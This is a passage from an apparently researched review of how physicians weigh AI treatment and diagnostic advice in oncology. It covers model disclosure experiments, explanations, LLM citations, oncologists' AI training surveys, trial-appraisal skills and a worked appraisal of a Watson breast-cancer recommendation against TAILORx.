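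| Chose blue after seeing the trial | 0 of 32 | 7 of 32 | 7 of 32 |
| Chose blue after seeing the prediction | 21 | 25 | 30 |
| Chose blue after disclosure | 22 | 27 | 29 |
| Average confidence before disclosure | 6.3 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Average confidence after disclosure | 6.8 | 6.4 | 5.5 |

In case C, the man was fully active and had healthy kidneys, so both the trial and the model applied to him. Every physician chose red at first. After seeing the prediction, 21 switched to blue, before learning anything about how the model had been trained or tested. One more switched after that information was disclosed, and it was reassuring.

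In case K, the patient needed a lot of help at home and had kidney disease, so neither source applied to him. Of the 25 physicians who had first chosen red, 23 switched to blue when they saw the prediction. The 32 physicians then learned that the model's training data included no patients like him, and only three changed their choice. The number choosing blue fell by one, so two of the three must have returned to red and one moved to blue.

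Comparing case K with case G shows the effect of disclosure most clearly. The man in case G was just as unwell but had healthy kidneys and resembled the patients the model was trained on. The physicians received opposite information about the model in the two cases but made almost the same choices. The comparison isn't perfect, because kidney disease may have affected their choices in other ways.

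The physicians' confidence did change after disclosure. On average, it rose by 0.3 to 1.2 points in each of the eight cases where the model had trained on similar patients, and fell by 0.7 to 1.8 points in each of the four where it had not. Ratings of the model's reliability rose and fell in the same cases. The physicians evidently understood that a poor match between the patient and the training data was a reason for doubt, but in case K most of them kept the treatment that the model supported.

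Disclosure had more effect on choices in two other cases where the model fitted the man poorly. The model had predicted more side effects with blue, and some physicians had switched to red. After learning about the training data, six physicians in one case and nine in the other moved to blue. The trial favoured red, so its results do not explain this move, and these physicians had probably stopped believing the prediction about side effects. Neither change passed the study's strictest statistical test, which corrects for its many comparisons.

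### The replication check

For the fourth step, the physicians read that the researchers had selected patients from ordinary records who resembled those in the trial, and had tested whether the model's predictions for them reproduced the trial's result. A model that passes this check has probably accounted for doctors' tendency to give sicker and healthier patients different treatments.

In one case, the man was too unwell for the trial but resembled the patients the model was trained on. Average confidence rose from 7.2 to 7.6 when the check succeeded and fell to 5.8 when it failed. Twenty-seven chose red before the check, 27 after it succeeded and 26 after it failed.

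At the end of the study, Hussain and colleagues asked the physicians to describe the check in their own words, and 20 of the 32 were unsure or got it wrong. Some of the answers that counted as correct were vague, such as "Verifying reproducibility".

Not knowing how a model was checked can matter, even though doctors use many blood tests without knowing the chemistry. The check covered only patients who resembled those in the trial, and this man would not have qualified for the trial. The model's success in the check was therefore only indirect evidence that it would be right about him, and a physician who did not know how the check worked could not have realised this.

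### When following the model was defensible

Hussain and colleagues interpret the early switches to blue as consistent with automation bias. That is plausible, but the experiment has no right answers to judge the choices against, and a careful doctor could have justified choosing blue in both C and K.

The trial in case C reported an average for everyone enrolled, so Red could help most patients and still do nothing for those with high-risk genetics. The model's prediction was specific to such a patient. But the timing is hard to defend, because two-thirds of the physicians abandoned a randomised trial for the model before they knew anything about it.

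In case K, following the trial was no safer than following the model, because the man would not have qualified for the trial. The disclosure also included a good result from testing on patients from other hospitals. The model scored 0.91 for ranking them by how long they would do well, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One fellow said in an interview that the gap in the training data was "a disclaimer and not a big deal since it had good performance".

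That reasoning has two weaknesses. A high overall score can hide poor performance in patients with kidney disease, just as Predict's good overall accuracy hid its errors in older women. The score also measures only how well the model ranks patients, which is little help in judging which treatment is better for any of them. A model that overestimated every patient's survival on blue by a year would rank the patients just as well but recommend blue too often.

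The design may also have understated the value of disclosure. Physicians had to choose red or blue. In a clinic, a doctor whose confidence had dropped might call a colleague or take the case to a tumour board. Physicians learned about the training data only after choosing a treatment based on the prediction, and people are often reluctant to reverse a decision they have just made. However, the screen labelled the trial "Population Level" and the model "Patient Level", which may have made the model look more relevant than it was.

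Six physicians later worked through case K again while explaining their thinking to a researcher. All six chose blue after seeing the prediction, and four of them went back to red after the disclosure, compared with two of 30 in the main experiment. The researchers suspect that being observed affected the decisions. Explaining their choices aloud may also have made the physicians take the disclosure more seriously, but six volunteers are too few to tell.

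Only 11.3% of the 284 physicians invited took part, and all were under 40. Half were not training in cancer medicine. Hussain and colleagues do not report the residents' choices separately from the fellows', so the study can't show whether knowing more about myeloma would have helped. It included three attendings, so it provides almost no evidence about experienced oncologists.

### Explanations of single predictions

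Information about training and testing describes a model in general, while an explanation is meant to show what influenced one output, for example by highlighting part of an X-ray. A doctor could then, in principle, reject advice that was based on something irrelevant.

Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2022 and 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Without AI predictions, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from models the researchers had deliberately biased.

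| Change in accuracy | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Participants' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites as evidence against relying on explanations. Accuracy fell further without them, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.7 points worse with explanations to 7.2 points better. The explanations may have helped a little, but they clearly did not prevent the fall in accuracy.

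Other studies suggest that explanations often make people more willing to accept advice, whether good or bad. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an LLM's written explanations increased physicians' agreement with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained significant errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of advice from AI systems that combine several kinds of data, explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode 40.0% of incorrect advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the gain must have come from following correct advice more often.

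Explanations sometimes improve clinicians' accuracy very little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced it. The second increase could be due to chance. Clinicians may also not notice how an explanation influences them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports that in a radiography experiment the type of explanation affected how receptive radiologists were to AI advice, largely without their knowledge.

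The same paper describes a 2023 study in which less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. A small study of treatment advice for diabetes found a similar pattern. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, asked four junior and four senior clinicians to set insulin doses for 40 cases. Compared with an expert panel's doses, the clinicians were off by an average of 1.14 units when working alone, 1.01 when they saw the AI's dose, and 0.89 when they also saw the ten factors that had influenced it most. The error was not significantly smaller with the explanation than with the AI's dose alone, but average confidence rose at each step, from 7.2 to 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10. Accuracy improved mainly among the junior clinicians.

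He and colleagues then took ten cases and made the explanations nonsensical by shuffling the factors and the size of their effects. The benefit of the software shrank, and in some cases the clinicians did worse than without it. Junior clinicians were affected most. The result is hard to interpret because the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so a clinician who sensibly became less confident after reading a nonsensical explanation would have scored lower.

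### Reasons and citations from LLMs

LLM output can include reasons in ordinary sentences, which a doctor can compare with the patient's record more easily than a highlighted patch on an image. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

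Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's mistakes.

Their more detailed results only partly support this. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its diagnostic accuracy to 80%, from 75% for the bare diagnosis. When the model was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning adopted the wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, compared with 25.0% or 30.6% for those who saw a bare diagnosis, depending on whether the few words that came with it were correct. In cases where the format did not change whether the model was right, the reasoning made no significant difference. The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for the model's accuracy, so there may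 be a real benefit, but it seems to come mainly from radiologists accepting good advice more often.

The list of five diagnoses was much riskier. When its first entry was wrong, radiologists chose that entry in 63% to 80% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses. Treatment platforms often present ranked lists too, so it would be worth testing whether these affect oncologists the same way.

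Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, would discourage people from asking models to give reasons at all. They worry that the reasons given may not be the real ones, and that fluent reasoning can make an LLM look like an expert worth deferring to. This objection is strong if the doctor treats the reasoning as a record of how the model worked, but a doctor can also treat it as an argument. Suppose a model recommends chemotherapy for the 78-year-old woman, and its reasoning states that her heart is healthy. An oncologist who knows about her heart failure has found an error, whether or not that statement influenced the advice. This works only for claims the doctor can check, and an inexperienced doctor may not be able to check a claim about how a drug performs in women of her age.

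Citations should make such claims easier to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer multiple-choice questions on skin disease. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an LLM's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

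| | No citation seemed to support the LLM's answer | At least one citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| LLM right, physician wrong at first: adopted the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| LLM wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

When the citations looked unconvincing, the physicians rejected almost all the wrong advice, so checking them helped. But in nearly half the cases where the LLM was wrong and the physician had been right, at least one passage seemed to support the wrong answer, and most physicians then gave up their correct answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can concern the right disease and the right drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question. For the woman with heart failure, an example would be a real trial of the recommended chemotherapy in younger, healthier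 patients.

The second row rests on only 48 decisions. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing the LLM's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have rated them more generously. An experiment that randomly varied the quality of the citations would test whether that quality itself affects physicians' judgments. Doctors in a clinic may not read the passages. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to the source.

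### Who can use the information

In the myeloma experiment, the best argument for disclosure is that physicians' confidence moved in the right direction in all 12 cases. They rated their comfort with machine learning at 2.2 out of 5 but still recognised that a model is less reliable for patients unlike those it was trained on. Doubt is useful if it leads to a second opinion or a longer conversation with the patient, but the experiment allowed neither.

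The radiotherapy software that Niraula and colleagues tested had more detailed displays, which plotted the uncertainty in its recommendation and showed where each patient stood relative to others. But every doctor saw these displays, so the study can't show whether the displays helped doctors judge which recommendations to trust.

Disclosure may be more useful to regulators, guideline panels and hospital purchasing committees than to a doctor in clinic, because they can spend weeks on a model and employ a statistician. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* argues that verifying what a system does leads to safe use more reliably than explaining it to users. Hussain and colleagues likewise do not expect each clinician to appraise every model. They propose that regulators screen models first, and that the software warn users when a patient is unlike those in the training data. The software could also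 withhold its prediction for such patients.

Outside experts can test some models without the maker's help, but disclosure makes their work much easier. Without disclosure, Keikes and colleagues needed 190 invented patients to learn how closely Watson followed two guidelines. An auditor who knew that a platform had been trained on few women over 75 with heart failure could test it on those patients first.

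Testing of this kind can also show the oncologist in which direction a model errs and by how much, which is more useful than a description of the training data. The physicians in case K learned only that the model might be wrong. The Dutch study of Predict found that the latest version overestimated ten-year survival by about 12 percentage points for women like the 78-year-old. An oncologist can correct for that error without knowing how the model works, although the myeloma experiment did not test whether doctors would act on such a figure.

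## What do oncologists know now, and what would they have to learn?

Predict overestimates survival in some older women, but oncologists can use this finding only if they know about it and know how to act on it. Surveys suggest that many oncologists have had no training in AI. Experiments suggest that many doctors also struggle to interpret the results of clinical trials. Without that skill, they cannot appraise a platform's advice, however well they understand the software.

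### Surveys of knowledge and training

The most representative survey is *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Hantel, Walsh and colleagues. They posted questionnaires to a random sample of 399 US oncologists between November 2022 and July 2023 and received 204 replies, a response rate of 52.7%. Among respondents, 53.4% had no training in AI, even counting lectures, and 45.3% said they were familiar with clinical decision models, the category that includes treatment platforms.

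Of the oncologists surveyed, 76.5% agreed that oncologists should protect patients from biased AI, but only 27.9% felt confident that they could tell how representative a model's data were. Allowing for sampling error, the share of all US oncologists who feel this confident is probably between 22% and 34%, provided that those who did not reply resemble those who did.

Hantel and colleagues also asked oncologists what they would do if an approved AI model recommended a different regimen from the one they had planned. The most common response, from 36.8%, was to present both options and let the patient decide. That is reasonable when both regimens are sound and the choice depends on what the patient values, but the patient is less able than the oncologist to notice if the model has made a mistake. Most respondents did not think patients needed to be able to explain such a model, and about a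 third of this group would still have left the decision to the patient.

Training was much more common in academic practices (73.3%) than elsewhere (35.2%). The generalists for whom companies design LLM tools mostly work outside academic centres, so training is less common where it is more needed. Academic oncologists were more likely to feel confident about judging data, and their odds of preferring the AI's regimen to their own were about three times as high. They may have understood the technology better or been less cautious. The scenario had no right answer, so the survey results fit either explanation.

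Schadler, Klopp and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge and Use of Artificial Intelligence Among Oncology Faculty and Trainees*, adapted the same questionnaire for MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston in the spring of 2025. They advertised it by mass email, in meetings and in person, and 227 of roughly 2,000 eligible people responded. People interested in AI may have been more willing to take part. Only 26 respondents were trainees, and 14 of those worked in research, so the survey is almost no help in judging what trainee oncologists know.

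Confidence rose steeply with training. Among respondents with a master's degree or doctorate in AI, 92% felt able to judge whether a dataset was representative, compared with about 70% of those who had taken courses or certificate programmes and 27% of those with no AI training. The group with degrees may have been very small, since 11 out of 12 is 92%. About half of all respondents did not know where to find reliable material for learning about AI, and 93% thought they would benefit from training. The most common use of AI was summarising academic or research information, so some of these doctors and researchers were probably already reading LLM summaries of trials.

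Kaddu-Mulindwa, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology*, invited all 42 oncologists in Luxembourg to take a survey in early 2026, and 25 answered. All 25 had used LLMs, but 22 had no formal training in AI. Twenty-two expected to carry the main legal responsibility for AI errors. Five said they used LLMs for clinical decision support. But respondents decided for themselves what counted as decision support, and Kaddu-Mulindwa and colleagues remark that most of this use was for documentation, so fewer than five may have used an LLM to help choose a treatment.

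The share without training was 53% in the American survey and 88% in the Luxembourg survey. This difference is not evidence that training has declined, because the surveys covered different countries and the Luxembourg one covered only formal training.

All three surveys measured what oncologists believe about their own abilities, and none tested whether they could find a flaw in a model's data. Someone with a doctorate in AI is probably better at judging a dataset, but a short course could easily raise confidence more than skill. Physicians may also underrate themselves. Those in the myeloma experiment understood more about the model's limits than their low comfort ratings suggested. The surveys are good evidence that oncologists want training and often haven't had it, but only weak evidence of how many could spot bad advice today.

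### How well doctors read trial results

Skill in reading trials is easier to test, because the questions have right answers. For *Physician Interpretation of Data of Uncertain Clinical Utility*, a study for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Boudewyns, O'Donoghue and colleagues showed 1,531 doctors a two-page sales leaflet for an invented cancer drug. Just under half were oncologists, and the rest were primary care doctors who had recently prescribed cancer drugs. Each leaflet contained one of three graphs, all showing results too weak to establish that the drug helped patients.

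| Graph | Weakness of the data | Recognised that the data did not clearly show clinical benefit | Called the evidence strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest plot (hazard ratios for subgroups of patients) | Exploratory subgroup analyses | 43% | 25% |
| Kaplan-Meier curve (share of patients still alive over time) | Early look at survival, not statistically significant | 41% | 22% |
| Bar chart of several outcomes | Pooled analysis with flaws in its method | 52% | 17% |

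The doctors also answered five questions about the analysis, its results and its limits. They could look back at the leaflet while answering, and on average got about three right. The item on clinical benefit was true-or-false, and the doctors who saw the forest plot or the survival curve scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

Many of them noticed that the evidence was weak but still believed in the benefit. Of those who saw the survival curve, 78% called the evidence preliminary or insufficient, but 59% agreed that the data clearly translated into clinical benefit, so at least 37% did both. Some may have taken the statement to mean, correctly, that longer survival would matter to patients. Even so, the result resembles that of the myeloma experiment, in which doubts rarely changed physicians' choices.

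When the leaflet included a warning that nobody could yet conclude that the drug improved survival, 44% of doctors answered the question about benefit correctly, compared with 31% of those who saw only the curve. More general cautions beside the other two graphs made no clear difference to that answer. A platform that cites a survival curve without its caveats therefore leaves doctors in much the same position as those who saw only the curve.

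The study is limited as evidence about oncologists because Boudewyns and colleagues did not report the oncologists' scores separately from those of the primary care doctors, and the sample was not designed to represent either group.

Research experience does not fully protect doctors from *spin*, wording that makes a treatment sound more effective than the results show. *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014) tested 300 clinicians who had published trials, worked on them as investigators or reviewed research grants. Each read the abstract of a cancer trial whose main result was not statistically significant. Half read the original abstract, which contained spin, and half read a version rewritten to remove it. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who read the original rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial (confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated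 the trial as less rigorous, so they too seem to have sensed a problem without fully allowing for it. The effect is small, but an LLM tool that retrieves abstracts could pass such wording on to doctors with much less research experience.

The choice of statistic can also matter. *Interpretation of time-to-event outcomes in randomized trials* (Weir, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that presented the results of cancer trials as a hazard ratio, a difference in average survival time over a fixed period, or both. Boudewyns and colleagues cite it as evidence that how a trial's results are presented affects how beneficial a treatment seems.

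The KEYNOTE-604 trial, discussed in *Pitfall in the Design and Analysis of Comparative Oncology Trials*, shows how a hazard ratio can mislead. It compared pembrolizumab with a placebo in advanced small-cell lung cancer. The hazard ratio for the cancer growing or the patient dying was 0.75. If that ratio had stayed constant, pembrolizumab would have raised the median time before either event from 4.3 months to about 5.7 (4.3 ÷ 0.75). The actual medians were 4.3 months with the placebo and 4.5 with pembrolizumab.

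This is because the two groups did equally well for the first four months, and by then nearly half the patients had got worse. Any benefit came later, to those whose cancer was still under control. The paper concludes that the ratio of 0.75 is not clinically interpretable. That may go too far, since a late benefit to some patients is still a benefit. But a platform that reports only the ratio leaves out when the benefit came and which patients got it, which most patients would want to know.

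Doctors also have to notice what a trial measured. Many cancer trials use a surrogate endpoint, an outcome that researchers can measure sooner than survival and hope will predict it. A common one is progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer growing. *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology* gives the example of bevacizumab for breast cancer, which won approval after one trial showed it delayed progression. Later trials found a smaller delay, no improvement in survival and more side effects, and the regulator withdrew the approval. A doctor who had read only the first trial, and understood its result, would still have been wrong to expect longer survival.

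Clinicians outside oncology also struggle with statistics. *Is the p-value properly interpreted by critical care professionals?* found that many intensive care doctors and respiratory therapists did not understand p-values, the usual measure of statistical significance. Poor understanding was more common among those without training in research methods. This suggests the skill can be taught, though people who are good at statistics may also be more likely to seek such training.

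### A curriculum in layers

An oncologist who wanted to appraise a platform's advice would need to learn five things, of which only the last three concern AI.

| Layer | What the oncologist learns to do | Example of a test question |
|---|---|---|
| Trial appraisal | Work out the benefit for one patient, and recognise surrogate endpoints and exploratory subgroups | The hazard ratio is 0.75. How much longer will a typical patient go without progression? |
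| Guideline grading | Find the grade of a recommendation and what it rests on | Does this NCCN 2A recommendation come from a small trial or from the panel's experience? |
| Knowledge of the platform | State its sources, version, date, patient population and way of weighting evidence | Could this version have used a trial published last month? |
| Checking an output | Compare the facts with the patient's record and the citations with the original papers | Did the cited trial enrol women of this patient's age? |
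| Deciding how far to rely on it | Accept, reject or seek help with each part of the advice | Which part would you follow, and what would change your mind? |

Trial appraisal comes first because the other skills depend on it. An oncologist who opens every citation but misreads hazard ratios can still approve bad advice without realising it. Training programmes already teach trial appraisal to some extent, so AI platforms mainly give them a reason to teach it better and to test it.

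Guideline grading matters because a platform can follow a guideline correctly and still give doubtful advice. When *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology* appeared, the NCCN guideline still listed bevacizumab for breast cancer, although the FDA had revoked its approval for that use. A platform built on NCCN guidelines could have recommended the drug without making an error. To judge that recommendation, an oncologist would have had to know that a guideline listing, FDA approval and proof of longer survival are separate things.

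Knowledge of the platform goes out of date fastest. According to McNamara and colleagues, oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had trained Watson's breast cancer software on more than 550 cases, about twice the number in other accounts. A doctor who had learned the lower figure might have been right about an earlier version. Colliver and colleagues warn that with general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, both the model and how it retrieves documents can change without the user knowing. It would make sense for one person in a hospital to keep these facts current for everyone else, as pharmacists do with drug information.

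*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* lists questions that a doctor should ask about any AI tool: which patients it was trained on, how the developers tested it, how accurate it was, which cases it tends to get wrong, whether it works equally well in different groups, and what it is meant for. Several of these questions are hard to answer without some technical knowledge.

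Developers often set aside a random fifth or quarter of their patients to test a model on (Hoebers, Wee and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial intelligence research in radiation oncology*). Those patients come from the same hospitals as the rest, with the same scanners and treatment habits, so the model will usually do better on them than on patients elsewhere. An oncologist who reads "accuracy on unseen patients" should therefore ask where the patients came from.

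The same guide explains several types of machine learning, such as supervised and self-supervised learning. This knowledge would help clinicians take part in developing AI, as Hoebers and colleagues want them to, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to give a particular woman chemotherapy. If teaching time is short, it would be better spent on where test patients came from than on types of machine learning.

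Oncologists checking an output should start with the information the platform was given. In ESMO's *Harnessing Large Language Models in oncology*, the oncologist Miriam Koopman warns that gaps in an electronic record can lead an LLM to invent clinical details. Oncologists should therefore look especially carefully at any fact in the output that they do not remember from the record.

Deciding how far to rely on advice is the hardest layer to teach, partly because platforms seldom present their uncertainty in a usable way. Colliver and colleagues propose that a platform should give the probability that each treatment is the best one, such as 60% for one regimen. A doctor would need to understand that this leaves a 40% chance that another treatment is better, and that the 60% is an estimate. Such a probability is also much harder to check than a survival forecast, because nobody finds out how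 a patient would have done on a different treatment.

A trainee probably needs the whole course. An experienced oncologist covering an unfamiliar tumour type may need only a refresher on reading trials and to learn about recent trials in that disease, which no AI course will cover.

### A worked appraisal

One of the cases on which Watson and the breast specialists at Hackensack disagreed was that of a 77-year-old woman with a stage I tumour and no cancer in her lymph nodes. The tumour measured more than 0.5 cm but no more than 1 cm. It was of intermediate grade, positive for the oestrogen receptor, and negative for the progesterone receptor and HER2. Her result was "intermediate" on Oncotype DX, which measures the activity of 21 genes in the tumour and gives a recurrence score from 0 to 100.

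Watson recommended CMF, a combination of three chemotherapy drugs, presumably followed by hormone therapy. Two of the three specialists chose hormone therapy alone. McNamara and colleagues list no choice for the third, who either accepted Watson's advice or did not assess this case.

An oncologist checking the patient data should first ask for the actual score, because "intermediate" has had two meanings. The test's original intermediate range was 18 to 30. TAILORx, the large trial that later examined whether women with intermediate scores need chemotherapy, used 11 to 25.

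| Recurrence score | Original category | Treatment in TAILORx |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | Low | Hormone therapy alone |
| 11 to 17 | Low | Assigned at random to hormone therapy with or without chemotherapy |
| 18 to 25 | Intermediate | Assigned at random to hormone therapy with or without chemotherapy |
| 26 to 30 | Intermediate | Chemotherapy and hormone therapy |
| 31 to 100 | High | Chemotherapy and hormone therapy |

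TAILORx compared the two treatments in women with scores between 18 and 25. It assigned chemotherapy to every woman with a score between 26 and 30, so it cannot show whether chemotherapy helped them. If a platform or the specialists saw only the word "intermediate", they could not tell which of these ranges her score was in.

The next step is to read the trial, TAILORx, which Joseph Sparano and colleagues published in the New England Journal of Medicine in June 2018. They randomly assigned 6,711 women with scores from 11 to 25 to hormone therapy alone or hormone therapy with chemotherapy. After nine years, 83.3% of those on hormone therapy alone were alive without a recurrence or a new invasive cancer, compared with 84.3% of those who also had chemotherapy. The hazard ratio for hormone therapy alone compared with the combination was 1.08, with a confidence interval of 0.94 to 1.24.

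A ratio of 1.24 would be the worst plausible result for women who skipped chemotherapy. By Predict's formula, about 81% of them (0.843^1.24) would be free of cancer at nine years, so chemotherapy might have kept about three more women in a hundred free of cancer for that long. At the other end of the interval, chemotherapy would have made outcomes slightly worse. The trial did find signs of a benefit in women aged 50 or younger with scores of 16 or more, but this subgroup result calls for caution and does not apply to a woman of 77.

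Her tumour would probably have qualified for the trial, which accepted tumours as small as 0.6 cm if they were of intermediate or high grade. But the trial enrolled women only up to the age of 75, so strictly speaking it provides no evidence about her. Even so, she has fewer years in which a recurrence could appear than most of the women in the trial, and chemotherapy would probably be harder on her, so her age mostly strengthens the case for hormone therapy alone. The age limit would be a much better objection to relying on the trial if its results had favoured chemotherapy and Watson had cited it.

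The doctors at Hackensack saw these patients between August 2017 and April 2018, and the accompanying database of treatment records ran to 9 May 2018. At that time, the value of chemotherapy for intermediate scores was uncertain. The TAILORx results came out a few weeks later, so it would be unfair to fault Watson's advice for not reflecting them, and the treating oncologists could not have known them either.

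An oncologist who knew at the time that Watson tended to recommend aggressive treatment for older women would still have had a reason to look for evidence in women over 75 before prescribing three chemotherapy drugs for a tumour this small.

McNamara and colleagues published their study in September 2019, 15 months after the TAILORx results became available, but still counted a woman's switch from hormone therapy to CMF as an improvement. If her score was 25 or lower, the later evidence suggests the switch made her treatment worse.

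Given what we now know, an oncologist who has the patient's score could decide how far to follow Watson. If the score is 25 or lower, the oncologist should reject the chemotherapy and keep the hormone therapy. If it is from 26 to 30, the choice is less clear and would be worth discussing at a tumour board, along with the patient's general health and wishes. These decisions require knowing that the TAILORx trial exists, when it appeared and whom it enrolled, but not how Watson's software worked. An oncologist who mainly treats leukaemia might well not know this about the trial.

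### What societies and checklists cover

ESMO's guidance on LLMs, ELCAP, covers the last three layers only in outline. Twenty experts agreed on its 23 statements between November 2024 and February 2025. For tools that doctors use, ESMO (2025) calls for formal validation, openness about limitations and human accountability. These requirements apply mainly to developers and hospitals. They give an oncologist good reasons to refuse an untested tool, but no method for appraising a single recommendation. Koopman says clinicians need more education, and mentions publications, recommendations and a congress on AI as ways to provide it.

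The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) is among the bodies that support bringing AI into oncology training, according to Colliver and colleagues. Its Guidelines Assistant helps oncologists find the right guideline passage but doesn't teach them to appraise it, which takes skills from the first two layers.

A checklist from 2025 is closer to what an individual oncologist needs. European Medical Journal's *New Checklist Empowers Clinicians to Assess AI in Cancer Care* describes two tools that oncologists and AI experts developed from 24 published articles. One is a yes-or-no list for quickly checking whether a model meets recognised standards. The other is a set of open questions for examining more closely how the model was developed and how it might affect patients. The developers applied both tools to four examples of AI in cancer care, which shows that people can use them but not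 that using them improves decisions.

Checklists of this kind assess a model, but an oncologist has to judge its advice for a particular patient. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI*, a 2026 review, concludes that no existing framework on its own tells a doctor whether a tool is safe for a specific patient. The 77-year-old's case supports that conclusion. In May 2018, Watson could have passed every item on a checklist about training data and testing, and its advice for her would still have needed rechecking a month later.

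### Learning under supervision

Trainees learn much of their judgement from senior doctors who question their decisions. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, want supervisors to question trainees' use of AI in the same way. They worry that doctors who leave a task to AI may lose the skill ("deskilling"), and that trainees who rely on AI from the start may never acquire it ("never-skilling") or may learn the AI's mistakes as if they were correct ("mis-skilling"). They cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from an LLM.

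Their method is called DEFT-AI, for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and AI recommendation. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a set of slides, describes the steps. The supervisor first asks for the trainee's own reasoning and the questions the trainee typed, to separate the trainee's thinking from the AI's output. The supervisor then asks for evidence on both sides and asks whether the trainee read the cited sources. Next, the trainee considers where they and the AI disagreed and which was right. The supervisor then teaches whatever was missing and, finally, advises on how to use AI in future.

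With the 77-year-old, a supervisor might first ask what the trainee would have prescribed before seeing Watson's advice. The supervisor learns more from the answer "hormone therapy, but Watson said CMF" than from a plan for CMF alone. The supervisor could then ask for the recurrence score, the best evidence against chemotherapy and the trial's upper age limit. Answering these questions takes only a few minutes and lets the trainee practise both appraising trials and checking Watson's output on a real decision.

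The method depends on the supervisor, who may know less about AI than the trainee. Most of the questions about this woman concern breast cancer, so this gap matters mainly for questions about the platform, such as whether its latest version includes a certain trial. The method is also little help to a qualified oncologist who works alone, because no one is there to ask the questions.

Colliver and colleagues suggest regularly assessing whether qualified oncologists understand the principles of AI and what they mean for patients. They model this on the quality schemes that pathology laboratories use for tests such as HER2, in which an outside body typically sends every laboratory the same samples and compares the results. A scheme closer to that model would send every oncologist the same few cases each year, some with good advice from a platform and some with bad, and record which advice they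 accepted. This would measure their ability to judge advice, which they could only report on in the surveys. A panel would have to agree on the answers beforehand and revise them as new trials appeared, as it would have had to in June 2018 for women with intermediate recurrence scores.

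## Do training and practice make clinicians better at catching errors?

Doctors can learn about AI from a course or from working with it, but it is unclear whether either makes them better at rejecting bad advice. Almost all the evidence comes from outside oncology, and most of it concerns diagnosis, where a case usually has one right answer, rather than treatment.

### Two trials of trained physicians

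The two main trials of trained doctors took place in Pakistan and were led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences. All participants were licensed physicians with 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate an LLM's output critically.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a randomized trial of 60 physicians, run between December 2024 and May 2025. Each physician had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases, using either the usual medical resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4o. Graders scored each physician's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Among the 58 physicians who finished, those with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% and those without it averaged 42.6%. Both groups spent about ten minutes on each case.

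This large benefit came from the LLM. Everyone in the trial had taken the training, so the result does not show what the training added.

The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. LUMS reports that physicians outperformed the LLM in 31% of cases, and Qazi said these involved warning signs and details of context that the LLM seemed to have missed. Physicians who could tell which cases these were would have beaten the LLM overall, but the trained physicians evidently could not do so often enough.

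The training looks more effective than this when compared with an earlier American trial. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4, but did not test training. According to Sánchez, the median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The American physicians therefore closed about a tenth of the gap between the unaided score and GPT-4's, compared with about 70% of the equivalent gap for the trained physicians in Pakistan.

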